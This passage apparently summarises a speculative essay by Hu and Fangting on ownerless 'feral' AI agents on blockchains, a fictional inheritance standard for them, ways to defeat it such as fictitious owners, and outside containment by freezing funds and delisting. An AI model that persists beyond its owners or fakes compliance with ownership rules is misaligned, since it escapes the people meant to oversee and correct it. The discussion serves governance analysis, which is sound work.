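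Hu and Fangting write that an agent like this cannot die and can only go bankrupt, since anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money. This is true of a smart contract, such as the ones that sold pictures to pay for copies of themselves, but not of an agent whose host deletes its files when it stops paying rent.

A fictional Ethereum standard, written as speculative design and dated February 20, 2035, requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, a community of verified humans votes on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent becomes common property. ERC-7878, a real proposal from 2025, would implement part of this idea by letting people leave their tokens to someone in a will recorded on the blockchain.

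They then looked for ways to break their own rules. Criminals could bribe witnesses to report a living owner as dead and take over the agent, or hide a real death and keep the income. A valuable agent that passed automatically to an heir would give that heir a motive for murder. Stricter checks would help, but each would bring back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. An agent might also appear to satisfy the rules with a fictitious owner.

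Hu and Fangting admit that compliance would be voluntary, since a developer could leave the standard out. They expect people to contain feral agents from the outside, as they would an invasive species. Websites would stop listing the agents, stablecoin issuers would freeze their money, and data services would refuse to supply them. Some people might defend certain feral agents, just as American law protects wild mustangs while landowners shoot feral pigs.
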